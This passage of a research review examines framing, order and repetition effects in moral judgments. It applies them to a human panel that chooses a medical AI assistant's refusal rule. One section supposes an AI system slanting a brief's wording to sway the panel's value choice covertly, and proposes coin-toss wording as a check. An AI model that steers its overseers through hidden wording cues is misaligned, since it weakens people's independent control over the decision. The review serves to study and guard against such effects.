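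Even people who really do change their rule may not have reconsidered, in the sense of changing their choice for a reason they have come to accept. Keswani and colleagues point out that people might simplify because practice has taught them what they care about, or because they are tired. Someone trying to learn their values would have reason to respect only the first kind of simplification. When asked at the end how they had decided, the people with steadier answers tended to name more facts than their choices reflected. This makes it less likely that they simplified deliberately, although the difference between groups was barely significant.

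Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked more directly for signs that people had reconsidered by bringing 241 of them back for a third session. Changes made for good reasons should have lasted, but people who had switched sides between the first and second sessions had about five times the odds of switching between the second and third. People who scored high on a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely to switch. About 16% of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind on at least one, and they accounted for about a fifth of the switches. Most of the other switches probably had no reason behind them, though people don't always remember their reasons.

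### Changes within and between sessions

Keswani and colleagues' figure of 6–20% combines changes within a session and changes between sessions. Their data could be used to separate the two, because the six kidney pairs came up twice in each session. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, describe a way to do this called true-and-error theory. It assumes that a person's true preference stays fixed within a block of questions but may change between blocks, so two different answers to the same question within a block must involve an error.

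Suppose answers flip 12% of the time within a session and 20% of the time between sessions. If a fraction *c* of preferences changed in between, then

between-session flips = within-session flips + *c* × (1 − 2 × within-session flips)

The last factor accounts for errors that can hide a change. Someone who now prefers Patient B may pick Patient A by mistake and seem not to have changed preference. Here *c* is 0.08/0.76, or about 10.5%. If the two flip rates had been equal, there would be no sign of changed preferences, and wavering could explain all the instability.

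Comparing how often people change their answers within a session and between sessions would also help the designer of a panel test decide how long to wait between readings. If most changes occur within a session, a two-week gap adds little noise and gives people time to forget their first answer. If most occur between sessions, a shorter gap would be safer.

Spicer and colleagues provide some evidence on this from gambles. In their second experiment, 28 people made the same choices 12 times in three sessions spread over a week. Consistency fell as more blocks of questions separated two answers, but after accounting for that separation, the researchers found no difference in consistency between answers from the same session and answers from different ones. Consistency also declined in their first experiment, which took place in a single session, so treating every change within a session as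 error may be too strict. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, propose a version of the theory in which true preferences drift gradually.

Practice, by contrast, made people more consistent. As they repeated the choices, they moved toward simpler rules, such as choosing the gamble less likely to end in the worst result, but they didn't get better at picking the gamble with the higher average payout. People who have judged 60 kidney pairs may likewise be more consistent than a panel reading its first brief.

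### What the repeat baseline can and can't remove

When people read the same brief twice, random variation raises the flip rate but leaves the net shift near zero. Imagine a panel of 1,000 in which 800 members prefer Rule A, 200 prefer Rule B, and each member answers against their preference 10% of the time. On the first reading, about 720 of the 800 choose Rule A, as do about 20 of the 200, for a total of 740. The total is about 740 again on the second reading, so the net shift is about zero. But about 90 members have switched from Rule A to Rule B and another 90 from Rule B to Rule A, which gives a flip rate of 18%, as the formula predicts.

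Noise shrinks a real net shift to 1 − 2*e* of its true size, so with 10% departures, a true shift of 15 points would show up as 12. Noise cancels out only if it is equally common under both wordings. If "answers 900" produces 5% departures and a more confusing "refuses 100" produces 20%, the same panel would give Rule A 77% and then 68%, a net shift of 9 points without any change in what people prefer. The panel's decision would still depend on the wording, but the remedy would be to write a clearer sentence.

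To correct for noise, the excess flip rate is the share of the panel that flips between the two wordings minus the share that flips when the same brief is repeated. If 25% flip between wordings and 15% flip on the repeat, the excess flip rate is 10 percentage points.

This subtraction gives too low an estimate because random flips can undo flips caused by wording, just as errors can hide a changed preference between sessions. The same formula gives 0.10/(1 − 2 × 0.15), so about 14% of members would have a preference that follows the wording.

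The subtraction also assumes that the two comparisons differ only in wording, so the delay, answer format and surrounding questions should match. Memory is harder to equalize, because members will recognize an identical brief more easily than a reworded one. If they then repeat their earlier answer, the baseline will be too low and the excess too high. Keswani and colleagues hid their six pairs among other cases, but a panel that reads one brief twice has no other cases to obscure the repetition.

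A more basic limitation is that the excess flip rate can be much smaller than the net shift when people have no firm preference for the wording to reverse. Suppose every member has a 60% chance of choosing Rule A after reading "answers 900" and a 40% chance after reading "refuses 100", a net shift of 20 points. Members who read the same brief twice give different answers 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), while those who read each brief once do so 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The excess flip rate is the difference between these, only 4 points.

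If instead 80% of members always give the same answer and the other 20% always follow the wording, the net shift is again 20 points, but nobody flips on repetition and the excess flip rate is 20 points. In general, if a person's two answers are independent and the baseline averages both wordings, the excess flip rate is the average squared change in people's chances of choosing Rule A, so a small change in everyone's chances barely raises it.

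So a low excess flip rate doesn't show that wording is harmless, and the net shift should remain the main measure. But the two measures together can show how to interpret Demaree-Cotton's estimate that framing determines 20% of moral judgments, which she left open. An excess flip rate near 4 points would suggest that everyone follows the frame one time in five, while a rate near 20 points would suggest that a fifth of people always follow it.

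### Framing and repetition in the same people

Hollard et al. measured how often people changed their choices when a question was reworded and when it was repeated unchanged. They tested 41 people, most of them students in Paris. On each question, participants received a sum such as €10 and could either keep €4 for certain or gamble the whole sum with a 40% chance of keeping it. The other wording described the certain option as "lose €6". Everyone answered 16 questions in each wording, then a set of different questions, then the original 32 again.

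Over both rounds, people gambled 42.6% of the time under the "keep" wording and 49.5% under the "lose" wording, a net shift of 7 points. When asked exactly the same question again minutes later, they changed their answer about 30% of the time. Attributing every change between wordings to the wording would therefore greatly overestimate its influence.

People whose choices were less stable were not more susceptible to framing on the net measure, which is flips in the direction of the frame minus flips against it (a correlation of −0.04). Hollard et al. conclude that the two kinds of inconsistency are unrelated, which goes further than their data support. With 41 people, the result is compatible with a true correlation of 0.25 in either direction. When they counted the flips separately, instability correlated with flips in the direction of the frame (0.38) and with flips against it (0.57).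 Random variation would produce this pattern, because it adds to both counts and cancels out in the difference.

When people answer the same wording twice, they also don't always switch equally in both directions. Under "lose", gambling fell from 54.8% in the first round to 44.3% in the second, and roughly twice as many answers moved toward the sure amount as away from it. Under "keep", gambling fell from 45.5% to 40.0%. If everyone had seen the "lose" questions first and the "keep" questions later, this general drop in gambling would have looked like a framing effect. A panel test therefore needs to start half its members with each wording, even when it has a repeat group.

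In the study's first round, 13 of the 41 participants appeared to be frame-defiers, people who move against a frame, because they gambled less under "lose" than under "keep". But each person's score is based on only 16 pairs of noisy choices. By a rough calculation, about seven people would have shown this pattern by chance even if the wording had raised everyone's tendency to gamble by the same 9 points. Some of the other six may be real defiers, but identifying them would take many more questions per person, which a panel deciding on one refusal rule can't provide.

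## Whether "200 saved" and "400 die" say the same thing

It is fair to expect people to judge two briefs the same way only when the briefs are equivalent. Even the disease problem, the standard example of equivalent frames, may not meet that condition, because "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400.

### "At least 200"

In everyday language a number can mean "exactly", "at least", "at most" or "about", depending on context. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, argues that many readers of the disease problem take the numbers as minimums. The gamble saves 200 people on average. If the certain program saves *at least* 200, it may save more, so it is better than the gamble. If *at least* 400 people die under it, no more than 200 survive, so the gamble is better. Readers who choose this way produce the usual framing effect without contradicting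 themselves.

Mandel tested this with a version about 600 people in a war zone. After choosing, 64% of participants said they had understood the number in the certain option as "at least", 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who answered "at least".

This is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants reported their reading after choosing, so some may have picked the reading that justified their choice, which would produce the same pattern. The "exactly" group was also less than a third of the sample, so a moderate effect there could have gone undetected.

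Changing the text is a better test because researchers can randomly assign people to the clearer version. Mandel did this by adding the word "exactly", which halved the net shift. But he had only about 38 people per version, and Simmons and Nelson point out in *Exactly* (2013) that a reduction of that size could easily be chance. They repeated the experiment with about 98 people per version and found a strong framing effect despite the word "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had been getting the same result in his classes every year.

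Another way to remove the ambiguity is to state both halves of the outcome. DeKay (2026) did this in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, with 1,697 American adults and four scenarios about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. In the disease scenario, one version gave the numbers "saved" and "not saved", and the other gave the numbers who "die" and "do not die".

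| Experiment | Certain option | Chose it under gain wording | Chose it under loss wording | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandel | Usual wording | 58% | 26% | 32 points |
| Mandel | With "exactly" | 59% | 43% | 16 points |
| Simonsohn's classes (two years) | With "exactly" | 63% | 25% | 38 points |
| DeKay | Usual wording | 76% | 52% | 24 points |
| DeKay | Both halves stated | 75% | 65% | 10 points |

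Stating both the number saved and the number who die removed more than half of the effect in DeKay's experiment, but not all of it. Earlier studies, including one of Mandel's, had found no effect with complete descriptions. DeKay notes that in most of those studies fewer than 100 people read such descriptions, too few to detect a small effect reliably.

Some of the remaining 10 points could come from different readings of the numbers. When Mandel stated both halves, the share who read the number as exact rose only to 59%, while 24% still read it as "at least" and 17% as "at most".

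The best evidence that these readings matter comes from a version of the problem that includes an explanation for the numbers. When Mandel told people that only 200 doses of vaccine would be available, 71% took "200 will be saved" to mean at most 200, and 64% took "400 will die" to mean at least 400. Those readings are equivalent, because if at most 200 of the 600 people survive, at least 400 die. Mandel cites an earlier study in which people received the same explanation and showed no framing effect.

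Schwitzgebel and Cushman raise a different objection in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. Their participants answered one problem worded in terms of people saved and another worded in terms of deaths. Answers to the second problem were closer to an even split than answers to the first. If an "at least" reading explained the choices, the same wording should have had the same effect whether it came first or second.

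That doesn't rule out Mandel's explanation for the first problem. Carry-over from the first answer could produce the same result, and the opposite wording may make people notice the half of the outcome they had overlooked. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's other point is harder to answer. Philosophers who claimed expertise on framing were no less affected, though they presumably knew the problem well enough to know that the numbers are exact.

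McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) add in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that an "at least" reading is implausible for gambles with money, which also show framing effects. "At least" readings are common and probably enlarge the effect in the disease problem, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

### What a choice of wording gives away

Even when two sentences state exactly the same number, a reader can learn something from the writer's choice between them. McKenzie and colleagues call two descriptions logically equivalent if each must be true whenever the other is. They call them information equivalent only if hearing one rather than the other tells the listener nothing more that is relevant to the decision.

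A glass at the halfway mark is both half full and half empty, but speakers are more likely to call it half empty if it used to be full, and listeners can infer this history from the wording. Sher and McKenzie gave people a full cup of water and an empty one and asked them to pour water from one to the other, which left both cups with the same amount. They then asked for either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup". People asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to hand over the one that had started full.

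Wording can also reveal what a speaker thinks of something. In an earlier experiment, people playing research managers gave a team more money when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie instead asked participants to report a team's record to a manager, after describing the team as either very impressive or very unimpressive. Participants were more likely to mention the successes when the team had been described as impressive. A manager who hears about successes therefore has some evidence that the speaker rates the team highly, and giving it more money may be sensible.

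This shows that listeners *could* have good reasons to respond to wording. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues tested whether such inferences actually produce a framing effect, using a basketball player who "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60% of shots":

1. One group rated the player's value to a team. Those who read "made" rated him higher.
2. A second group estimated how often a typical player scores. Those who read "made" gave lower estimates, which makes 40% look better by comparison.
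3. A third group read both figures for the player, along with one estimate from the second group. They rated him higher if the estimate came from someone who had read "made".

The third group showed the usual difference even though everyone in it read the same description of the player. So the inference is enough to produce a framing effect, though it may not be the only cause in the first group. In a second experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball, and so had less need to guess what was typical, showed a much smaller effect. The wording of a medical problem affected them as much as it affected everyone else.

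McKenzie and colleagues don't claim that this explains the disease problem. Both programs in that problem have the same wording, so a hint would have to favor one program over the other, and nobody has shown that it does. The refusal-rule brief is more like the basketball example, because only the sentence about Rule A changes. Few panelists will know how many legitimate requests a medical assistant usually refuses, and "refuses 100 of 1,000" may lead them to think that 100 is a lot. Giving the figure for the assistant's current rule would leave them less to guess.

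### When the writer is an AI system

A panelist could also treat the wording as a hint about what the AI system recommends. She might reason that the system has seen all the evidence and chose to write "refuses", so it probably thinks Rule A is too strict.

Many people think this kind of reasoning is sensible when the writer is an expert. McKenzie and colleagues told participants that a doctor could describe a treatment as curing 80% of patients or as leaving 20% sick. Just over half said it would be in a patient's interest to let the wording influence her. Reading an argument against this made no significant difference.

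These experiments all involved human speakers, so they don't show whether an AI system's wording reveals its opinion. The research-team experiment could be adapted to test this. A researcher could give the system background evidence that makes Rule A look excellent or poor, keep the refusal figures the same, and count how often it writes "answers" and how often it writes "refuses".

If the AI's wording did reflect its opinion, a panelist who took the wording as a hint might be reasoning well. But the developers asked a panel because the choice depends on values, and a hint would let the AI influence that choice without defending its view. A net shift in the panel's judgments is therefore a concern even if every panelist is rational.

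The right remedy depends on the cause. If readers misunderstand the numbers, the brief needs to present them more clearly. If they read the wording as a hint about what the system recommends, the developers could choose the wording by coin toss and tell the panel so. Telling only some of the panel would also test this explanation. If the net shift is smaller among those who know about the coin toss, part of it probably came from reading the wording as a hint. The system could instead state its recommendation openly, but that might sway the panel more than the hint did.

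### When order supplies a reason

The order of cases or arguments raises a similar problem. Researchers often treat an order effect as an error because they assume that order gives nobody a reason to answer differently. Horne and Livengood argue that a first case can give people a reason that bears on the second. Someone whose second answer depends on what came first may then be updating her view in response to that reason.

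Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which people judged moral cases affected their judgments. They asked how bad it is to save five people from a runaway boxcar by diverting it toward one person. Each participant also judged a case in which someone puts one person in the boxcar's path, either with a push or through a trapdoor. On a seven-point scale, people who had already judged the push or the trapdoor rated diverting the boxcar one point worse (4.2 rather than 3.2). Judging the diversion first had a smaller effect, making the push seem 0.3 points less bad and the trapdoor 0.5.

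Reading about the push or the trapdoor may make people notice that saving the five means killing someone, which also counts against diverting the boxcar. Or people may feel surer about those cases and adjust their answer about the diversion to look consistent. Letting them revise their first answer would help to separate these explanations. If the first is right, people who judged the diversion first should want to rate it as worse after reading the other case.

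But updating can't justify every order effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants judged the first case before they had read the second, whereas the panel chooses after reading the whole brief. By then it has the same reasons in either order. Under the standard rule for updating beliefs, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by some factor. Suppose a panelist starts with even odds that Rule A is better. The harm figures double those odds, and the refusal figures cut them by a third. She ends at 1 × 2 × ⅔, or 4 to 3 in favor of Rule A, whichever figures she reads first.

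If putting Rule B first changes the panel's choice, that choice depends on more than the reasons in the brief. Members may be forgetting earlier arguments, or taking the order as another hint about what the writer prefers.

Updating is a bigger complication when the same people read both versions. A member who reads "refuses 100" second may think for the first time about the patients who were turned away, and change her mind because of them. She would be reconsidering, even though the facts haven't changed. The same problem arises when a panel decides several related briefs in one sitting. Comparing first answers from separate groups avoids this problem.

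### Checking that two briefs are equivalent

The first check is to list every fact in each version and confirm that a reader could work it out from the other. The refusal-rule brief fails this check. "Answers 900 of 1,000" implies "refuses 100" only if the assistant either answers or refuses every request, but it might also give a partial answer or ask a follow-up question. Both versions therefore need to state either that no other responses occurred or how many did.

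The numbers should also be hard to misread. Readers should be less likely to read "at least" into "In a test of 1,000 legitimate requests, Rule A answered exactly 900" than into a forecast. Printing both figures, 900 answered and 100 not answered, is clearer still, but it nearly eliminates the frame because the two versions would then differ only in which figure came first. It is therefore better to test this as a remedy than to include it in the original briefs.

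Even careful wording can leave readers with different impressions, so the researcher should ask readers what they understood. Each version can go to a separate group that answers such questions instead of choosing a rule. Asking the panel is riskier, because questions asked before the choice may influence it, and answers given afterward may be justifications for it.

| Question for readers | What a difference between versions would suggest |
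|---|---|
| Does Rule A refuse exactly 100 of 1,000 legitimate requests, at least 100, or at most 100? | They understand the numbers differently |
| Does Rule A refuse more or fewer requests than most medical assistants? | The wording hints at what is normal |
| Which rule do you think the writer prefers? | The wording hints at a recommendation |

Independent raters can look for differences that the drafter missed. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, used a language model for this when they built a large set of reworded scenarios to test the decisions of AI models. The rater, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each rewrite from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

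- **Structural integrity:** does the rewrite preserve the original facts?
- **Framing salience:** is the intended frame noticeable?
- **Framing purity:** does the rewrite avoid openly arguing for an option?
- **Naturalness:** does it read fluently?

In a note on their sample texts, Hwang and colleagues use different names for the criteria: scenario integrity, framing strength, fact preservation and neutrality of advocacy. The rater's scoring instructions use the first list.

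Three researchers with backgrounds in linguistics and discourse analysis rated a sample of the rewrites to check the model's scores. On average, the model's scores were within about a quarter of a point of theirs, but most scores were between 4 and 5, so even a careless rater could have come close. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the texts in the same order, was 0.81 for naturalness and 0.62 for structural integrity. Bunched scores can lower a correlation, but agreement was still weakest on structural integrity, the criterion that matters most for equivalence.

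Such a rater can miss changes in meaning, as one of their examples shows. In the original scenario, sacrificing a child could prevent a disaster that "might extinguish human civilization". The rewrite calls the disaster "certain and absolute" and makes the sacrifice the only way to prevent it. Both changes strengthen the case for the sacrifice, yet the rewrite received full marks on every criterion.

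Hwang and colleagues also accepted rewrites that scored 3 for structural integrity, a score that allows one or two minor details to be added or removed. The AI models they tested changed their decisions in 28.6% of reworded cases on average, and some of those changes may have happened because the facts differed.

A panel test needs only a few briefs, so people can check every sentence. A language model could do a first pass, but human raters who don't know which result the researcher expects should make the final decision. The researcher can test the raters too, by including a few briefs with a deliberate error, such as "might" changed to "will", and counting how many of these errors they catch.

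## Philosophers asked to reflect: a remedy that did not reduce the effect

If a panel still chooses differently after reading two equivalent briefs, one easy remedy is to ask members to slow down and think about how else the brief could have described the options. In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this on people who should have been good at it. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields.

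Half the participants, chosen at random, were asked to consider arguments for and against their first reaction, and how they might respond to "different ways of describing the case". After reading each case, they had to wait 15 seconds before answering. The control group got neither these instructions nor the wait.

Everyone judged two of the runaway boxcar cases, then two problems modeled on the disease problem. One was about a disease expected to kill 800 people and the other about a nuclear meltdown expected to kill 600. Each person read one problem under each wording, so only the answers to whichever problem came first are free of carry-over. Those answers showed a large framing effect:

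| | Chose the risky program under "die" | Chose it under "saved" | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% | 47 points |
| Others | 83% | 43% | 40 points |

The difference between philosophers and others could easily be due to chance. The table also combines the reflection group with the control group, so it doesn't show whether reflection helped.

### Comparing two net shifts

The remedy effect is the gap between the two groups' net shifts. Statisticians would call it an interaction, because the effect of the frame depends on reflection. Researchers need to test this gap directly, because finding a significant framing effect in the control group and a non-significant one in the reflection group doesn't show that reflection works. The two effects could be 15 and 12 points and fall on either side of the significance threshold by chance.

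Schwitzgebel and Cushman used a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of choosing the risky program. (If 80% choose it, the odds are 4 to 1.) Leaving out the terms for philosophers, the model is:

log odds = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × frame + *b*₂ × reflection + *b*₃ × frame × reflection

Frame is +1 for "die" and −1 for "saved", and reflection is +1 for the reflection group and −1 for the control group. The coefficient *b*₂ measures whether reflection makes people more willing to gamble, whatever the wording. The coefficient *b*₃ tests the remedy and would be negative if reflection weakened the framing effect. Neither coefficient differed significantly from zero.

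How much this null result rules out depends on the study's power, its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Schwitzgebel and Cushman report 95% power to detect an interaction with an odds ratio of 1.23, or its reciprocal, 0.81. Because of how the variables were coded, that figure understates how much the groups had to differ. Switching from "saved" to "die" changes the log odds by 2(*b*₁ + *b*₃) in the reflection group and by 2(*b*₁ − *b*₃) in the control group, a difference of 4*b*₃. The reported odds ratio corresponds to a single *b*₃, so it has to be raised to the fourth power. Since 1.23⁴ is about 2.3, the odds ratio for the wording had to be about 2.3 times as large in one group as in the other for the study to have 95% power.

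About 82% of all participants chose the risky program under "die" and 39% under "saved", a net shift of 43 points. If those were the control group's figures, a remedy of the detectable size would bring them to about 75% and 49%, a net shift of 26 points. That would reduce the original framing effect by 17 points, or two-fifths.

The 95% figure also applies to comparisons between philosophers and others, not to the comparison between reflection and control. By a rough calculation, the study had about a 90% chance of detecting a 17-point reduction in the framing effect and about a 50% chance of detecting a 10-point one. So the result is good evidence that reflection didn't remove as much as two-fifths of the framing effect, but weak evidence that it didn't remove a quarter. On a refusal-rule panel with a net shift of 15 points, a study of this size would have about a one-in-five chance of missing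 a remedy that eliminated the whole shift.

### Different answers, same dependence on order

The boxcar cases put the same instructions to a second test. Schwitzgebel and Cushman counted how many people gave both of their cases the same rating, and this depended heavily on which case came first:

| Pair of cases | Rated alike when the diversion came first | Rated alike when it came second |
|---|---|---|
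| Diverting the boxcar, pushing someone into its path | 24% | 45% |
| Diverting the boxcar, dropping someone through a trapdoor | 46% | 70% |

Reflection changed people's answers. In the reflection group, 39% rated their two cases alike, compared with 54% in the control group. Judging by the regression coefficients, this is probably because people who reflected rated the trapdoor about 0.7 points worse on the seven-point scale and the push about 0.3 points worse, while their ratings of the diversion hardly changed. But the order of the cases did not affect them detectably less than it affected the control group.

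A remedy can change people's answers without reducing the effect of the wording. If reflection lowered support for Rule A by five points under each wording of the refusal-rule brief, support would fall from 60% to 55% under "answers 900" and from 45% to 40% under "refuses 100". The net shift would still be 15 points, and Rule A would still win under one wording and lose under the other. In the philosophers' study, a researcher who had used only one order would have seen a 15-point change and might have credited reflection with correcting a bias. That change also doesn't show that people judged better after reflecting, because the instructions to think about variants of each case may simply have encouraged them to look for differences.

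The count of matching ratings is a fairly insensitive test of the remedy, because the order effect was only about 22 points. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had 95% power to detect an interaction only if reflection removed nearly all of that effect. If reflection had cut the effect in half, they would have had about an even chance of missing the change.

The ratings of the diversion are more informative because they use the whole seven-point scale. About 1,400 people rated it, and order moved their ratings by a full point on average. By a rough calculation, this gave an 85% chance of detecting a remedy that halved the effect. Reflection made no significant difference to this order effect either.

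### How much reflection took place

People in the reflection group took nearly twice as long to answer, so the instructions changed their behavior. But if the recorded times include the compulsory 15-second wait, the extra time people took by choice was modest and shrank as the questionnaire went on.

| Question | Median time, control | Median time, reflection | Extra time beyond the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
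| First boxcar case | 49 seconds | 98 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Second boxcar case | 34 seconds | 66 seconds | 17 seconds |
| First "saved" or "die" problem | 45 seconds | 77 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Second "saved" or "die" problem | 33 seconds | 59 seconds | 11 seconds |

Participants must have spent part of those 17 seconds reading the instructions, so they spent little time reflecting. The times also don't show what people were thinking about. Someone could spend the whole time thinking about the ethics of gambling with lives and never notice that "200 saved" leaves 600 dead. A panel test could check this by asking members to restate the key figure in writing, in a different way, before they choose.

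Giving readers the other description may work better than asking them to think of it. In DeKay's experiment, printing both descriptions removed more than half of the effect. The two studies differ too much to compare directly, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman also suggest looking at how choices are presented, along with training that gives people feedback.

The setting also limits how far the result applies, because the answers had no consequences and the puzzles were famous. Among the philosophers, 77% already knew the trolley problem, on which the boxcar cases are based, and 62% knew about framing effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman chose familiar puzzles to give experts the best chance of noticing the manipulation. But people who settled on an answer years ago may gain little from more reflection, whereas a panel reading a new brief might gain more.

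In *On Second Thought*, Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021) tried to get people to think harder by making them wait before answering, paying them, asking for their reasons or priming them to think analytically. None of this changed people's answers to philosophical puzzles about topics such as knowledge. The puzzles weren't moral, though, and the study tested whether answers changed, not whether framing effects shrank. Kneer and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people who scored high on tests of reflective thinking were no less sensitive to the order of the cases, or even to the font.

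By contrast, *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses* reports three studies in which more deliberation went with a smaller framing effect. This held even when the risky and safe options were worth the same on average, so people weren't just working out which was worth more. Given these results and the 2015 study's limited statistical power, it is too early to say that reflection never helps. The evidence still counts against relying on a short instruction to "think carefully" in a brief.

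Some philosophers would object that a 15-second pause isn't reflection. Kauppinen, whom Kneer and colleagues quote, takes reflection to be a dialogue in which someone varies the examples and draws out what each answer implies. A panel could hold a discussion like that before it votes, but the way the discussion leader words the questions could also sway the panel.

### Choosing experts instead

Developers could also pick panelists with training in ethics, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* that the order of moral cases affected philosophers about as much as it affected two comparison groups.

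The order of the cases even seemed to influence which principles philosophers accepted afterward. In the 2012 study, 62% endorsed the doctrine of double effect after one order and 46% after the other. This doctrine holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. The 2015 study didn't reproduce the result. Its figures were 59% and 62%, a difference in the opposite direction. If the earlier result is real, experts can cite a respectable principle to support a judgment that the order of the questions helped to create. A panelist's stated reasons would then be poor evidence that the wording didn't influence her.

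Within the 2015 sample, professors who specialized in ethics did no better than other philosophers, and possibly worse. The share who rated their two boxcar cases alike differed by 30 points between the two orders (26% and 56%), compared with 10 points for the other philosophers. That comparison included only 99 specialists and was one of many, and the difference between the groups wasn't quite significant. These subgroup tests could reliably detect only very large differences, so they can't rule out a moderate advantage for some kinds of expert. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found their result surprising and still suspect that the effects fade at some level of expertise.

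There is now some evidence that philosophers have an advantage over laypeople. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople, using a preregistered analysis. Averaged over all five, the wording affected both groups, and the smaller effect among philosophers could have been due to chance. The largest effect came from a version of the disease problem, which clearly affected philosophers too.

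But philosophers were less affected than laypeople on two of the five scenarios. One was the disease problem. In the other, a man can make a noise that diverts a shark away from five swimmers and toward a fisherman. The question then mentions either "the five swimmers being saved" or "the fisherman being killed". This is closer to an emphasis frame than an equivalent one, because the story states both consequences but each question stresses a different one. When Schwitzgebel asked how secure these differences were, Wiegmann replied that the disease difference would survive a correction for testing five scenarios but the shark difference would not.

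The two research teams therefore disagree about whether philosophers resist the framing effect in the disease problem better than other people. Their different comparison groups may explain part of the disagreement. Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared philosophers with people who had equally long educations, while Horvath and Wiegmann compared them with the general public, so any advantage in their study could come from education rather than philosophy. Horvath and Wiegmann add that nobody can predict without experiments which effects experts will resist. A developer who wants to rely on expert panelists would have to test them on the kind of brief they will read.

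### When people choose their own dose

Researchers can't randomly assign people to earn a doctorate, so even a clear advantage for philosophers wouldn't show that training caused it. The same problem can arise when researchers could have assigned a remedy at random but let participants choose it instead. In Chandramouli and Gernand's study, students could open up to four cards with more information, such as costs and side effects, before each choice between a safe option and a gamble. The students decided how many to open.

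| Cards opened | Chose the safe option, gain wording | Chose it, loss wording | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 69% | 49% | 19 points | 8 to 30 |
| 2 or 3 | 66% | 70% | −4 points | −18 to 12 |
| 4 | 67% | 61% | 6 points | −6 to 17 |

The last two rows don't show that information eliminated the framing effect. Chandramouli and Gernand had decided to call a difference negligible only if its whole confidence interval lay between −10 and 10 points, and neither interval did. This is a strict form of equivalence test, which tests whether an effect is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. A direct comparison of decisions made with few and with many cards gave *p* = 0.03 in one analysis and 0.06 in another, which is weak evidence that the wording mattered less when people opened more cards.

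Even a strong result would have been hard to interpret, because students who open more cards may also differ in other ways. Suppose half the students are careful readers whom the wording never affects, and the other half are hasty readers with a net shift of 20 points. If the careful readers open every card and the hasty ones open none, the net shift will be 0 with cards and 20 without, even though the cards had no effect. If a coin toss decided who read the cards, both groups would include both kinds of reader, and each would show a net shift of about 10.

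The students opened all four cards in 54% of decisions with gain wording but only 34% of those with loss wording, which always came last. Tired or bored students may therefore have made many of the loss decisions in the first row.

Chandramouli and Gernand set the card limit themselves for the six AI models in the same study, which avoids self-selection but raises another problem. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, and the models already chose the safe option at least 83% of the time under gain wording. The cards could therefore raise safe choices much more under loss wording, which would narrow the gap even if the models were as sensitive to wording as before. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points with no cards to 4 points with four. On the odds scale, however, wording still had a significant effect on GPT-4.1's choices at every card limit.

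The same thing could happen with a panel. A remedy might raise support for Rule A from 60% to 95% under one wording and from 45% to 91% under the other. The net shift would fall from 15 points to 4, which looks like success, but the odds ratio between the wordings would be about 1.8 before and 1.9 after, so the regression would show almost no interaction. The panel would now pick Rule A under either wording, but only because the remedy had pushed nearly everyone toward it.

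To test added information fairly, a researcher would need to use material that favors neither rule and randomly assign who receives it. The analysis should count everyone in the group they were assigned to, including those who skip the reading, because dropping them would again make the comparison depend on who chose to read.

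## Showing equivalent cases side by side: consistency and reconsideration

A developer could show panelists both wordings instead of asking them to imagine the one they haven't seen. The brief would print "answers 900 of 1,000" next to "refuses 100 of 1,000", and panelists could revise their choices. Psychologists call this joint evaluation, as opposed to separate evaluation, in which people judge one thing at a time.

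The most direct test of joint evaluation on moral judgments is *Fallible but improvable*. The 2026 conference program of ESPP (2026), the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, lists it as a talk by Veronika Luptakova, Alex Voorhoeve and Matteo Galizzi. After two exploratory studies, they ran a confirmatory experiment with 1,313 people, who rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. Everyone then rated the cases again in one of three ways:

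- one case at a time, as before
- with both cases of a pair on one screen
- with both cases on one screen, after a prompt that showed people their first answers and asked whether those answers were consistent

A person's inconsistency on a pair is the gap between their two ratings, which can range from 0 to 5. The five gaps add up to a score between 0 and 25. In the first round, people gave different ratings to 62% of the pairs. That percentage exaggerates the inconsistency because it includes gaps of one point, and the average gap in those pairs was only about 1.7 points. Some people would differ by a point even if they rated the same case twice.

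| | Separately again | Side by side | Side by side with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, first round | 5.11 | 5.10 | 5.26 |
| Average score, second round | 3.68 | 2.98 | 2.82 |
| Fall in the average score (calculated) | 28% | 42% | 46% |
| Average of individual reductions | 23% | 38% | 48% |
| Inconsistent pairs that became fully consistent | 38% | 52% | 51% |

Luptakova, Voorhoeve and Galizzi based their main tests on the individual reductions of 23%, 38% and 48%. They calculated each person's percentage reduction and then averaged the percentages, which isn't the same as calculating the fall in the group's average score. Suppose one person's score falls from 10 to 5 and another's rises from 2 to 3. Their reductions are 50% and −50%, which average zero, although the group's average score falls by a third, from 6 to 4. A small rise from a low starting score has a large effect on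 this kind of average. No percentage can be calculated for anyone who starts at zero, which is probably why the test of the first two groups covered 861 of their 878 members.

### What repetition does on its own

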